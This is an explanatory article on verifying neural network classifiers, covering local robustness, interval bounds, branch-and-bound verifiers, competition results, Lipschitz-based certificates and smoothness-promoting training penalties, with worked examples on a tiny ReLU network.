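# Training learned models for robustness and smoothness so that their behaviour is easier to verify

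## What does it mean to verify a learned model, and why is it hard?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, rather than running it many times and seeing no failures. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, dates it to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine for factorials always stops and returns the right number. Turing could compare the routine with a definition of the factorial, but nobody has such a definition for recognising a cat in a photograph, which is why people train a neural network to do it. Most learned models therefore cannot be proved fully correct in the way Turing's routine was.

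Researchers prove narrower properties instead. For example, they might prove that a collision-avoidance network will tell the pilot to turn right when an intruder comes from the left, or that a robot's controller will never exceed a speed limit near people. The most studied property is robustness, which means that a small change to the input should not change the answer. Robustness can be defined without saying what makes something a cat or any other class, so the same definition works for almost any classifier.

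### Classifiers, perturbations and margins

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of numbers, returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network computes f in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged.

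Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the scores are right on the training examples, but it doesn't constrain what f does a short distance away from them. As a result, changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a good classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described this in 2014, as *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) recounts. Researchers call an input changed in this way an adversarial example. Adversarial examples can also occur outside the laboratory. Albarghouthi cites an experiment in which light vandalism to a stop sign made a vision system miss it.

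To prove anything about "small changes" one has to say which changes count. The usual choice is a perturbation set that contains every input x′ in which no single value differs from the original x by more than a fixed amount ε. This is a limit on ℓ∞ distance, the largest change in any one input value. (The main alternative, ℓ2 distance, is ordinary straight-line distance.) The model is locally robust at an input x with correct class y if

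for every x′ in the perturbation set of x, the highest-scoring class of f(x′) is y.

Local robustness is more conveniently stated using the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is positive when the answer is right and zero on the decision boundary, where the answer changes. A model is locally robust at an input exactly when the smallest margin over the perturbation set is positive. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) states the verification problem as finding the sign of that minimum. Each input has its own perturbation set, so verifying a test set of 10,000 images means solving 10,000 separate minimisation problems, and the results do not apply to images outside those sets.

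### Testing, attacking and proving

There are too many perturbed inputs to find the smallest margin by trying them all. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a small image is a whole number, and ε allows it to fall by one, stay the same or rise by one. That gives up to 3^3072 images, a number with 1,466 digits. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a survey by Richard Mallah, concludes more generally that the input ranges of AI systems are too large to test exhaustively or even representatively, though tests still catch some failures.

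An attack searches more cleverly for inputs that the model gets wrong. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input a little in the direction that most increases the model's error, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the perturbation set. If PGD finds an input with a negative margin, the model is not robust on that set, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on that input. If PGD finds no such input, one may still exist. Xiao and colleagues note that later attacks broke most of the early defences against adversarial examples, which had looked sound under the attacks their inventors tried.

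Results from the annual competition for verification tools show this directly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems whose makers hid counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that searches with PGD alone, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN, the competition's overall winner, found 45.

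A proof has to cover the whole perturbation set at once. Exact verifiers and bounding methods both aim at this. An exact verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves local robustness or produces a counterexample. A bounding method is faster: it computes a range that certainly contains the outputs, but the range may be too wide, and then the method fails to prove something true. (Much of the literature says "complete" for exact verifiers and "incomplete" for bounding methods.)

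These ways of checking lead to different figures for the same model, and it is easy to mix them up. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks somebody tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has also proved local robustness. The quantity of real interest, the share of test inputs on which the model truly is correct and locally robust, usually remains unknown, but it lies between two of these:

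certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

A stronger attack can only lower empirical robust accuracy, and a stronger verifier can only raise certified accuracy. Certified accuracy may therefore be low either because the model is fragile or because the verifier ran out of time before it could prove that the model is robust.

### A network small enough to check by hand

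Take a network with inputs x1 and x2, two hidden values and two classes:

- a1 = x1 − x2 and a2 = 2·x1 + x2
- h1 = ReLU(a1) and h2 = ReLU(a2)
- margin = h2 − h1

Here h2 is the score of the correct class and h1 is the score of the other class. At the input (0.5, 0.5), the hidden values are a1 = 0 and a2 = 1.5, and the margin is 1.5. With ε = 0.1, each of the two input values can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. To verify the model here, we need to determine whether the margin is positive on that whole square.

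Interval arithmetic bounds a network's output by carrying a lower and an upper limit through the network in place of a single number. For example, the smallest possible difference is the smallest first term minus the largest second term, and other operations have similar rules.

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| a1 = x1 − x2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| a2 = 2·x1 + x2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
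| h1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| h2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| margin = h2 − h1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The margin is at least 1.0, so the network is locally robust at (0.5, 0.5). This proof covers infinitely many inputs and took about as much arithmetic as running the network twice.

The limit of 1.0 is safe, but no input reaches it. Interval arithmetic combines the smallest h2, which needs x1 = 0.4, with the largest h1, which needs x1 = 0.6. It treats the two hidden values as independent, even though both depend on the same x1.

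An exact answer requires splitting the ReLU on a1 into two cases. If a1 is negative or zero, h1 is 0 and the margin is 2·x1 + x2, which has a minimum of 1.2 at (0.4, 0.4). If a1 is positive, h1 equals x1 − x2 and the margin becomes (2·x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = x1 + 2·x2, which also cannot fall below 1.2 on the square. The exact minimum is therefore 1.2. An attack that started at (0.5, 0.5) and repeatedly moved to reduce the margin would have reached the same corner, but without the case analysis we would not know that this was the minimum.

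The difference between 1.0 and 1.2 is harmless at ε = 0.1, but it matters for larger perturbations. The interval limit on the margin is 1.5 − 5ε and the true minimum is 1.5 − 3ε, so interval arithmetic cannot prove robustness once ε reaches 0.3, even though the network is robust for every ε below 0.5. In deeper networks the limits become looser with each layer, because each starts from limits that are already too wide. In image classifiers for handwritten digits, Xiao and colleagues found that by the third layer, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of ReLUs that could switch between on and off by 128.5%.

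### Stable neurons, unstable neurons and branching

The ReLU on a2 needed no case split because its input stays between 1.2 and 1.8 over the whole perturbation set, and a ReLU passes positive inputs through unchanged. A neuron is stable if its input is always positive, as here, or always negative, in which case it always outputs zero. The ReLU on a1 is unstable because its input can take either sign.

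Stability matters because a network whose ReLUs are all fixed on or off is a linear function, and minimising a linear function over a box is easy. All of the difficulty comes from the unstable neurons, each of which can double the number of linear cases, so k of them give up to 2^k. A network of 1,000 ReLUs with 100 unstable will therefore probably be much easier to verify than a network of 200 ReLUs that are all unstable, a comparison Xiao and colleagues suggest. Even so, the larger network can have up to 2^100 cases, or about 10^30, which is too many for any program to check one by one.

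Modern exact verifiers avoid most of the cases by a method called branch and bound. The verifier first runs a bounding method on the whole problem. If the lower limit on the margin is positive, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into the case where it is on and the case where it is off, and bounds each case separately. It drops every case that it can prove safe and splits the rest again. (Some tools split the range of an input instead, which works well when there are only a few inputs.)

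On the tiny network with ε = 0.4, plain intervals give a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, which doesn't prove that the margin is positive. After one split, the two linear expressions from before, 2·x1 + x2 and x1 + 2·x2, are each at least 0.3, which completes the proof. The bound improves in the "on" case because the verifier keeps h1 as the expression x1 − x2. If it kept only the interval for h1, which still reaches up to 0.8, the bound would be no better than before the split. This is why the leading tools carry linear expressions in the inputs through the network, rather than only intervals.

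How many splits a proof needs depends on how good the bounds are, and in the worst case branch and bound visits every combination. There is a theoretical reason to expect that no exact method can always avoid such slow cases. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Xiao and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues report. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that could always quickly find one or rule one out would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

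The connection is that ReLU networks can encode logic problems. The 3-SAT problem asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses like "p or not q or r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(q − p − r) equals 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds, so a single hidden layer with one unit per clause can count the failures, and further units can reject inputs strictly between 0 and 1. An input with the right output then exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Edoardo Manino built 100 such networks for the competition, half from formulas with a solution and half from formulas without one. Two of the tools, NNV and n2v, found an input with the right output for all 50 solvable formulas but could not prove for any of the other 50 that none exists. This asymmetry is common because one input is enough to refute a property, while a proof has to cover every input. Four other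 tools settled all 100, though, so a worst-case theorem does not make every problem of this form hard in practice.

Another benchmark in the same competition uses Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function with fewer stable neurons. This makes the property harder to prove. A similar change to the tiny network replaces h2 with 1.5 + ReLU(a2 − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − a2). For ε = 0.1, every output on the perturbation set stays the same, but the network now has three unstable neurons instead of one, and nominally up to eight cases instead of two. On the Relusplitter problems, SuperSimple, which computes bounds and never splits, proved 28 of the 96 properties that hold, while α,β-CROWN proved all 96. The difficulty of a proof thus depends on how a network represents its function as well as on the function itself, and training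 influences both.

### What current verifiers can handle

The competition has run every year since 2020. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) found that the networks and the properties grew in size and complexity each year from 2020 to 2022. In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The organisers ran each tool on a single rented machine, typically with one graphics processor, and most problems had a time limit of a few minutes or less.

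| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
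| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu verification problems, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems with a limit of under two minutes per problem.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty, however. α,β-CROWN settled every problem on VGG16, a network of 138 million parameters, but only 61.5% of those on transformers roughly two thousand times smaller. Part of the difference comes from the choice of problems. Some of the VGG16 problems let only a single pixel vary, whereas the transformer problems let every value in the image vary, and the benchmark's makers had already removed those that a simple bounding method could prove. The rest comes from the architecture. Transformers, the design behind language models, multiply values together and use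 smooth nonlinear functions that do not split into two linear cases as a ReLU does. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that result deserves some caution. The makers had also removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, so the benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track.

Better engineering alone may not close these gaps quickly. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant. It settled 3,108 problems, nearly as many as the winner, and both tools did worst on largely the same benchmarks. Vibecheck settled 111 of the 200 transformer problems.

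Verification can fail to give an answer even for networks trained to be provable. In one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent method designed for this purpose and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 ended without an answer, after a total of about 35 days of computing. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, two of the networks compare as follows.

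| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer | True robust accuracy lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% and 72.62% |
| Wider version | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% and 74.61% |

The last column adds the unanswered share to the certified share. The wider network has clearly lower certified accuracy, but it is also harder to verify, so we can't tell which of the two is more robust. Kaulen concludes that exact verification has become a major bottleneck, and that better training is of limited use if the resulting guarantees take too long to establish.

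### Choosing a model with its verification in mind

Researchers can respond to these difficulties by building better verifiers for whatever networks people train, or by training networks that are easier for verifiers to handle. The second approach is called co-design, and it is well established in conventional software. The Future of Life Institute's survey describes "correct-by-construction" engineering, in which programmers develop a system together with its specification and proof. The survey also cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, as an example of what formal methods can achieve.

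Verification was a research priority in AI safety before there were many results. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that systems in safety-critical situations, such as self-driving cars, should be verifiable where possible. They distinguished verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). Their main design suggestion was to build an agent from components, prove guarantees for each one, and combine these into a guarantee for the whole. They also noted that formal verification is often hard to apply to physical systems, especially those not designed with verification in mind. The 2017 survey repeats both points.

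Both documents treat verifiability mainly as a matter of how engineers build a system. Xiao and colleagues applied this idea to training, arguing that treating training and verification as separate steps misses an opportunity. They called joining the two "co-design" and trained image classifiers that an exact verifier could check much faster than before.

Different training could have made the tiny network easier to verify. If training had ended with a1 = x1 − x2 − 0.3 and no other changes, a1 would lie between −0.5 and −0.1 at (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.1, so its ReLU would always be off. No neuron would be unstable, so the verifier would have nothing to split, and plain interval arithmetic would return the exact minimum margin of 1.2. But the change also moves the decision boundary. At (0.2, −0.2), the original network has a margin of −0.2 and chooses the other class, while the new one has a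 margin of +0.1 and does not. If the original answer at that point was right, the change that made the proof easier also made the network somewhat less accurate.

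## How do smoothness and clear margins make testing easier?

Changing one number in the tiny network made it easier to verify by fixing a neuron. Training can also help by limiting how fast the output changes as the input changes. We can then learn something about the output at every nearby input from one test.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the smallest number for which

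distance between f(x) and f(x′) ≤ L × distance between x and x′

for all pairs of inputs. A small L means a smooth function. The value depends on how we measure distance, so papers speak of an ℓ2 or an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant. A global constant covers all inputs. A local constant covers only a region, such as one perturbation set, and can be much smaller.

For a function with one output, L is the largest size of the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each input value), a standard fact set out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). ReLU networks have no gradient at the points where a ReLU switches, but Jordan and Dimakis (2020) proved in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* that the rule still holds if one uses the gradients on either side. For ℓ∞ distance, the size of a gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its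 entries, because every input value can move by the full amount at once.

In the tiny network, the margin is 2·x1 + x2 or x1 + 2·x2 wherever h2 is on. The slopes in each expression add up to 3, and no other part of the function is steeper, so L = 3. The margin at (0.5, 0.5) is 1.5, so it cannot reach zero until some input value has moved by at least 1.5/3 = 0.5. The case analysis gave the same answer, but interval arithmetic could not prove anything when ε was 0.3 or more. Once we know L, this proof needs only one run of the network.

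### From a margin to a guaranteed radius

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave the first formal guarantees of this kind for individual inputs, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extended them to ReLU networks. The most common version today comes from *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018), which uses a single ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L for the whole map from inputs to class scores. Suppose the margin at x is m and we change x by an ℓ2 distance r.

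1. The list of scores moves by an ℓ2 distance of at most L·r.
2. If the correct class's score falls by a and a rival's rises by b, the correct class's lead over that rival shrinks by a + b. Step 1 means that a² + b² ≤ (L·r)².
3. Under this limit, a + b is largest when a and b are equal, and then it is √2·L·r.

The original lead over every rival was at least m, so no input change smaller than m/(√2·L) can alter the answer. If we measure both inputs and scores by ℓ∞ distance, the bound becomes m/(2L), because a change of size r can then move both scores by the full L·r. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula and describes the radius as a lower limit on the distance to the decision boundary.

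The radius can be well below the true distance to the boundary. In the tiny network, the map from inputs to scores has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of about 2.30, which gives a radius of 0.46 at (0.5, 0.5), but the boundary is 0.67 away. Step 3 assumes that the scores change as much as the constant allows and that the change is split between them in the worst way, but no input does both. Dividing the margin by its own Lipschitz constant, √5 or about 2.24, gives 1.5/2.24 ≈ 0.67, which is the exact distance.

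A small Lipschitz constant L does not by itself guarantee a large radius. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) points out that dividing every score by ten divides both L and the margin by ten, so the radius stays the same. To enlarge the radius, training has to raise the margin relative to L.

### What a "clean" decision boundary can mean

People who want clean decision boundaries may have any of three properties in mind, and each helps a different kind of check.

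| Property | Measure | What it makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary is far from the data | Distance from each input to the nearest boundary point | Margin certificates, grids of tests, bounding methods |
| The boundary bends gently | Curvature of the score differences | Finding the nearest boundary point |
| The function has few linear pieces | Number of pieces that a perturbation set meets | Exact verification by splitting cases |

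A model can have one of these properties without the others. Brau and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, for which a simple formula gives an input's distance to the boundary. The boundary is flat and there is only one piece to check, but if the margins are small, so are the guaranteed radii. A function with thousands of shallow ripples can have large margins and still require an exact verifier to check thousands of cases.

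Curvature is how fast the gradient changes, measured by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, used a limit on curvature to look for the boundary point nearest to an input x0. If f is the difference between two class scores, this means minimising ½·‖x − x0‖² over the points where f(x) = 0, which is hard in general because f can have many dips. They instead minimised ½·‖x − x0‖² + η·f(x) over all x, for a fixed weight η. The distance term is a bowl with curvature 1 in every direction. If the curvature of f always lies between −K and K, the sum is still a bowl for any η between −1/K and 1/K, so simple descent finds its lowest point.

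The best such η gives a lower limit on the distance to the boundary, and if the lowest point happens to lie on the boundary, it is exactly the nearest boundary point. Singla and Feizi found provably nearest points for 44%, 23% and 20% of cases on networks of two, three and four layers that classified MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The method needs a tight limit K, since a very large K restricts η to a tiny range and shrinks the guaranteed radius towards zero. The theorems also require smooth units, so they do not apply directly to ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps.

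The number of linear pieces matters most for exact verifiers. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, note that this number can grow like n^((ℓ−1)·d) for a network with ℓ layers, n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs. A perturbation set usually meets only a few of these pieces, and fewer still if training has made more neurons stable.

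### When a finite set of tests amounts to a proof

Suppose some quantity, such as the distance between a robot arm and a person, must stay above a limit for every input in a region. At one test point, it exceeds the limit by γ. If the quantity has ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant L, it cannot fall below the limit until some input value has moved by more than γ/L, so the test covers a box of half-width γ/L. Once there are enough of these boxes to cover the region, the tests together prove that the quantity stays above the limit throughout it.

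On the unit square with γ = 0.5 and L = 10, each box is 0.1 wide, so the proof needs 10 × 10 = 100 tests. With L = 5, each box is 0.2 wide and 25 tests are enough. In general, a unit cube with d inputs needs (L/(2γ))^d tests, with L/(2γ) rounded up to a whole number.

| Inputs | Tests with L = 10 | Tests with L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 25 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 15,625 |
| 784 | 10^784 | about 10^548 |

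Halving the Lipschitz constant L divides the number of grid points to test by 2^d, where d is the number of inputs. With six inputs, that is a factor of 64, which can turn an impractical test campaign into an overnight one, so grids are a realistic option for some controllers. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so the grid would be far too large to test even after halving L.

The margin certificate is the special case in which one box covers the whole perturbation set. If the margin is slightly too small for that, a grid with two points per side needs 2^784 tests, or about 10^236, for a 784-pixel image. Lipschitz arguments on whole images are therefore practical almost only when a single test is enough, so a large margin relative to L is much more valuable for images than in low dimensions.

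The grid argument also requires more than ordinary testing does. Each test must record the margin by which the model passed, because a pass alone doesn't show that the model passes throughout the box. L must also be a proven upper limit over the whole region.

Random testing does not require L. If we draw 15,625 inputs at random from the six-dimensional cube and see no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 1 in 5,200 inputs drawn the same way. (The limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.) The same limit holds in 784 dimensions, but it applies only to how often failures occur. A failing region with sides of 0.2 fills 1/15,625 of the six-dimensional cube, and the random tests would have about a 37% chance of missing it. A grid of 15,625 tests would rule out such a region if L = 5 and every test passed by at least 0.5.

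When a model has more inputs, random tests are even less likely to hit rare failures. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial perturbations are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. A low failure rate on random inputs may be enough against sensor noise if the tests resemble the real noise, but it gives little protection against someone who searches for failures.

### Placing the tests where they matter

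A fixed grid tests just as densely where the output is far from its limit as where it is close. DeepGO, a tool presented in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018), uses the results of earlier tests to choose each new one. It finds the minimum of an output over a box of inputs to within a chosen error.

For a network with one input, if the output at y is w(y) and K is at least as large as the Lipschitz constant, the output at any other x is at least w(y) − K·|x − y|. On a graph, this lower bound is an upside-down V with its tip at the tested point, and the bounds from several tests combine into a saw-tooth line that the function cannot go below. DeepGO runs the network at the lowest point of this line, which replaces the deepest tooth with two shallower ones. It repeats this until the lowest point is close enough to the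 smallest output found so far.

For example, suppose the interval runs from 0 to 1, with K = 2, w(0) = 1.0 and w(1) = 0.6. The saw-tooth's lowest point is −0.2, at x = 0.6. If the network returns 0.9 there, the two new teeth reach only 0.35, so three runs prove that the output is positive on the whole interval. With K = 4, the same three values would prove only that the output stays above −0.25, and the search would have to continue.

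When several inputs vary, DeepGO nests these searches, so each evaluation for the first input is a full search over the others. The running time depends on how many inputs may vary and hardly at all on the number of neurons. On six networks with two inputs, DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average on a notebook computer. For a network with 1,000 neurons it took 1.8 seconds, compared with almost eight minutes for an earlier tool, SHERLOCK, on a more powerful machine. With images, however, Ruan and colleagues let only eight of 196 pixels vary. In one case they reported that the network's confidence that an image showed a zero could not fall below 74.36%, whatever values those pixels took.

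The saw-tooth is a valid bound only if K is at least L, but the practical version of DeepGO sets K slightly above the steepest slope between the points it has tried. Ruan and colleagues argue that this does not affect convergence, because the estimate exceeds L as the number of points goes to infinity. But a real search stops after finitely many points, and a short steep stretch between two of them could make K too small and the conclusion wrong. A sound proof needs an upper bound on L derived from the network's weights.

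### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant from the weights is about as hard as verification itself. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that it is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Jordan and Dimakis showed that approximating the constant is also hard. If the 3-SAT problem takes exponential time, as most researchers believe, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer even within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

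Having few inputs helps only if the network is also shallow. Froese and colleagues proved, under the same assumption, that listing all the linear pieces is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, and the number of pieces grows with both the number of inputs and the depth. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows that even with a single input, a deep network can split a line into exponentially many pieces. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always get within 4% of such a network's Lipschitz constant.

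Restricting the architecture does not always make the Lipschitz constant easy to compute. Input-convex networks, whose weights after the first layer are never negative, compute bowl-shaped functions that are easy to minimise. Their ℓ1 Lipschitz constant is also easy to compute. But Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parameterized Complexity of Lp-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* that the ℓ2 constant still becomes hard to compute as the number of inputs grows. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) independently proved in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* that the computation needed for a more accurate approximation also rises with the number of inputs.

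These are worst-case results, and exact computation is practical for small networks. Jordan and Dimakis computed local Lipschitz constants for networks with 60 hidden units in about a minute each. Designers can also avoid the problem by building a network from layers whose constants they control.

### What a loose estimate costs

For large networks, the usual upper limit on L is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. This product is never too low, because two functions in sequence cannot stretch a distance by more than the product of their constants. In the tiny network, the ℓ∞ constants are 3 for the first layer, 1 for the ReLUs and 2 for the final subtraction, so the product is 6, twice the true value. Using 6 instead of 3 reduces the guaranteed radius at (0.5, 0.5) from 0.5 to 0.25, which is smaller than the radius that plain interval arithmetic guarantees.

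The error usually grows with depth. The product is exact only if, at every step, the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux calculated that if the directions are random and each layer has one dominant direction, each layer of ReLUs makes the product overestimate the true constant by another factor of about π. For a network with five linear layers, the product would then be about 100 times too large. In their experiments with two inputs, where a dense search finds the true constant quite accurately, a ten-layer network had a constant of about 17, but the product was 19,248. A grid of tests based on the product would need over a million times as many points as one based on the true constant.

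Jordan and Dimakis used their exact method to measure the errors of faster methods. The table shows results for small networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, with a perturbation of 0.1 per pixel, and for small networks with ten inputs that they trained on artificial data. CLEVER is the estimator from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

| Method | Guarantee | Error, digits | Error, artificial data |
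|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at random points | Lower limit | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | None | −37% | +28% |
| Exact method stopped at its linear relaxation | Upper limit | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip | Upper limit | +63% | +388% |
| Product of layers | Upper limit | +213% | +997% |

If the estimate of the constant is 42% too low, the radius comes out about 1.7 times too large and the certificate may be false. An estimate that is 213% too high keeps the certificate true but shrinks the radius to less than a third of what the real constant would give.

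Tsuzuku and colleagues examined what reduces the guaranteed radius for a network they had trained in the ordinary way on MNIST. They estimated that their upper limit on the global constant was 39.9 times too large. Replacing the true global constant with the true local one would have increased the radius by only another factor of 1.13, so nearly all of the avoidable loss came from the loose limit.

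They then trained the same architecture with the computed limit inside the loss, adding √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class, where c is the radius they wanted to guarantee. The loss was therefore low only if the correct class won by that much. Training can lower this loss by removing slack in the computed limit as well as by making the function smoother, and the overestimate fell from 39.9 to 1.42. The median guaranteed ℓ2 radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. For comparison, the median perturbation an attack needed to fool the ordinary network was 0.97.

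## Can a training penalty or adversarial training produce a smooth function?

Tsuzuku and colleagues obtained their larger radii by computing a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant at every training step. Most attempts to train smooth networks use less computation. They either add a penalty on how the loss behaves near each training example, or run an attack there and train on the inputs it finds. Both approaches change the function a great deal, but neither provides a proof of how the trained network behaves.

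The ordinary training loss at an input x, written ℓ(x), is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The network turns its scores into probabilities with a standard formula called softmax. The loss is close to zero when the probability of the correct class is close to one, and it rises as the margin falls.

### Penalising the slope

The oldest of these penalties is on the size of the input gradient:

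ℓ(x) + λ·‖∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, credit the idea to Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun, who called it double backpropagation in 1992. The name refers to the second pass through the network needed to differentiate the gradient.

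Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty as a defence on small image networks for digits, house numbers and letters. Their main attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. The penalised networks resisted examples built to fool other networks, and at large ε they generally did better than networks trained on FGSM examples. But they seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients.

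One reason to expect trouble is that the penalty depends only on the slope at the training input itself. Take a model with one input and the margin

m(x) = 1 − ReLU(40·(x − 0.05)),

with a training example at x = 0 and ε = 0.1. The slope at 0 is exactly zero, so the gradient penalty is zero too. But the margin starts to fall at 0.05, and at 0.1 it is −1, so the model is not locally robust.

### Penalising curvature

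A natural repair is to compare the gradient at the training input with the gradient a short distance away. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used this penalty:

ℓ(x) + λ·‖∇ℓ(x + h·z) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

The direction z follows the signs of the gradient, because the loss tends to bend most in that direction, and h is the length of the step. h can't be too small, because the scores in a ReLU network have zero curvature at almost every point and bend only where a ReLU switches. In the one-input example, the slope of the margin doesn't change over a step of 0.02 to the right, but it changes by 40 over a step of 0.06.

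Their theory treats the loss as quadratic near x. Suppose its gradient has length g, its largest curvature is ν, and it has to rise by c before the answer changes. The ℓ2 distance to the nearest adversarial example is then at least

(g/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With g = c = 1, this distance is close to 1 when the curvature ν is tiny, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12. Real losses are not quadratic, so we can use the formula to explain why curvature should matter, but not to certify a network.

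Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had seen that adversarial training made a network much flatter around the data, and they wanted to know whether the flatness caused the robustness or was a side effect. So they trained for flatness alone. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, twenty extra passes of training with the penalty raised a wide network's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 0.0% to 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 83.1%. On a smaller network, the gap to adversarial training was wider, at 36.3% against 43.7%. Flatness therefore seems to account for most of adversarial training's robustness gain, though perhaps not all.

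Flatter networks are also easier to test. At ε = 4/255, an ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack, but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD, so anyone testing with FGSM alone would have greatly overestimated its robustness. A network trained on adversarial examples kept 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

### Penalising departures from a straight line

The curvature penalty compares only two points. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead looked for the worst point in the whole perturbation set. For a change δ, the gradient predicts a loss of ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x), and their measure is the largest error of that prediction:

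E(x) = max over δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

It follows directly that, for every δ in the set,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + E(x).

The loss cannot rise much if both terms on the right are small, so Qin and colleagues added both to the training loss, each with its own weight. In the one-input example, the same measure applied to the margin is 2, because extrapolating from the gradient gives a margin of 1 at x = 0.1 and the true margin is −1.

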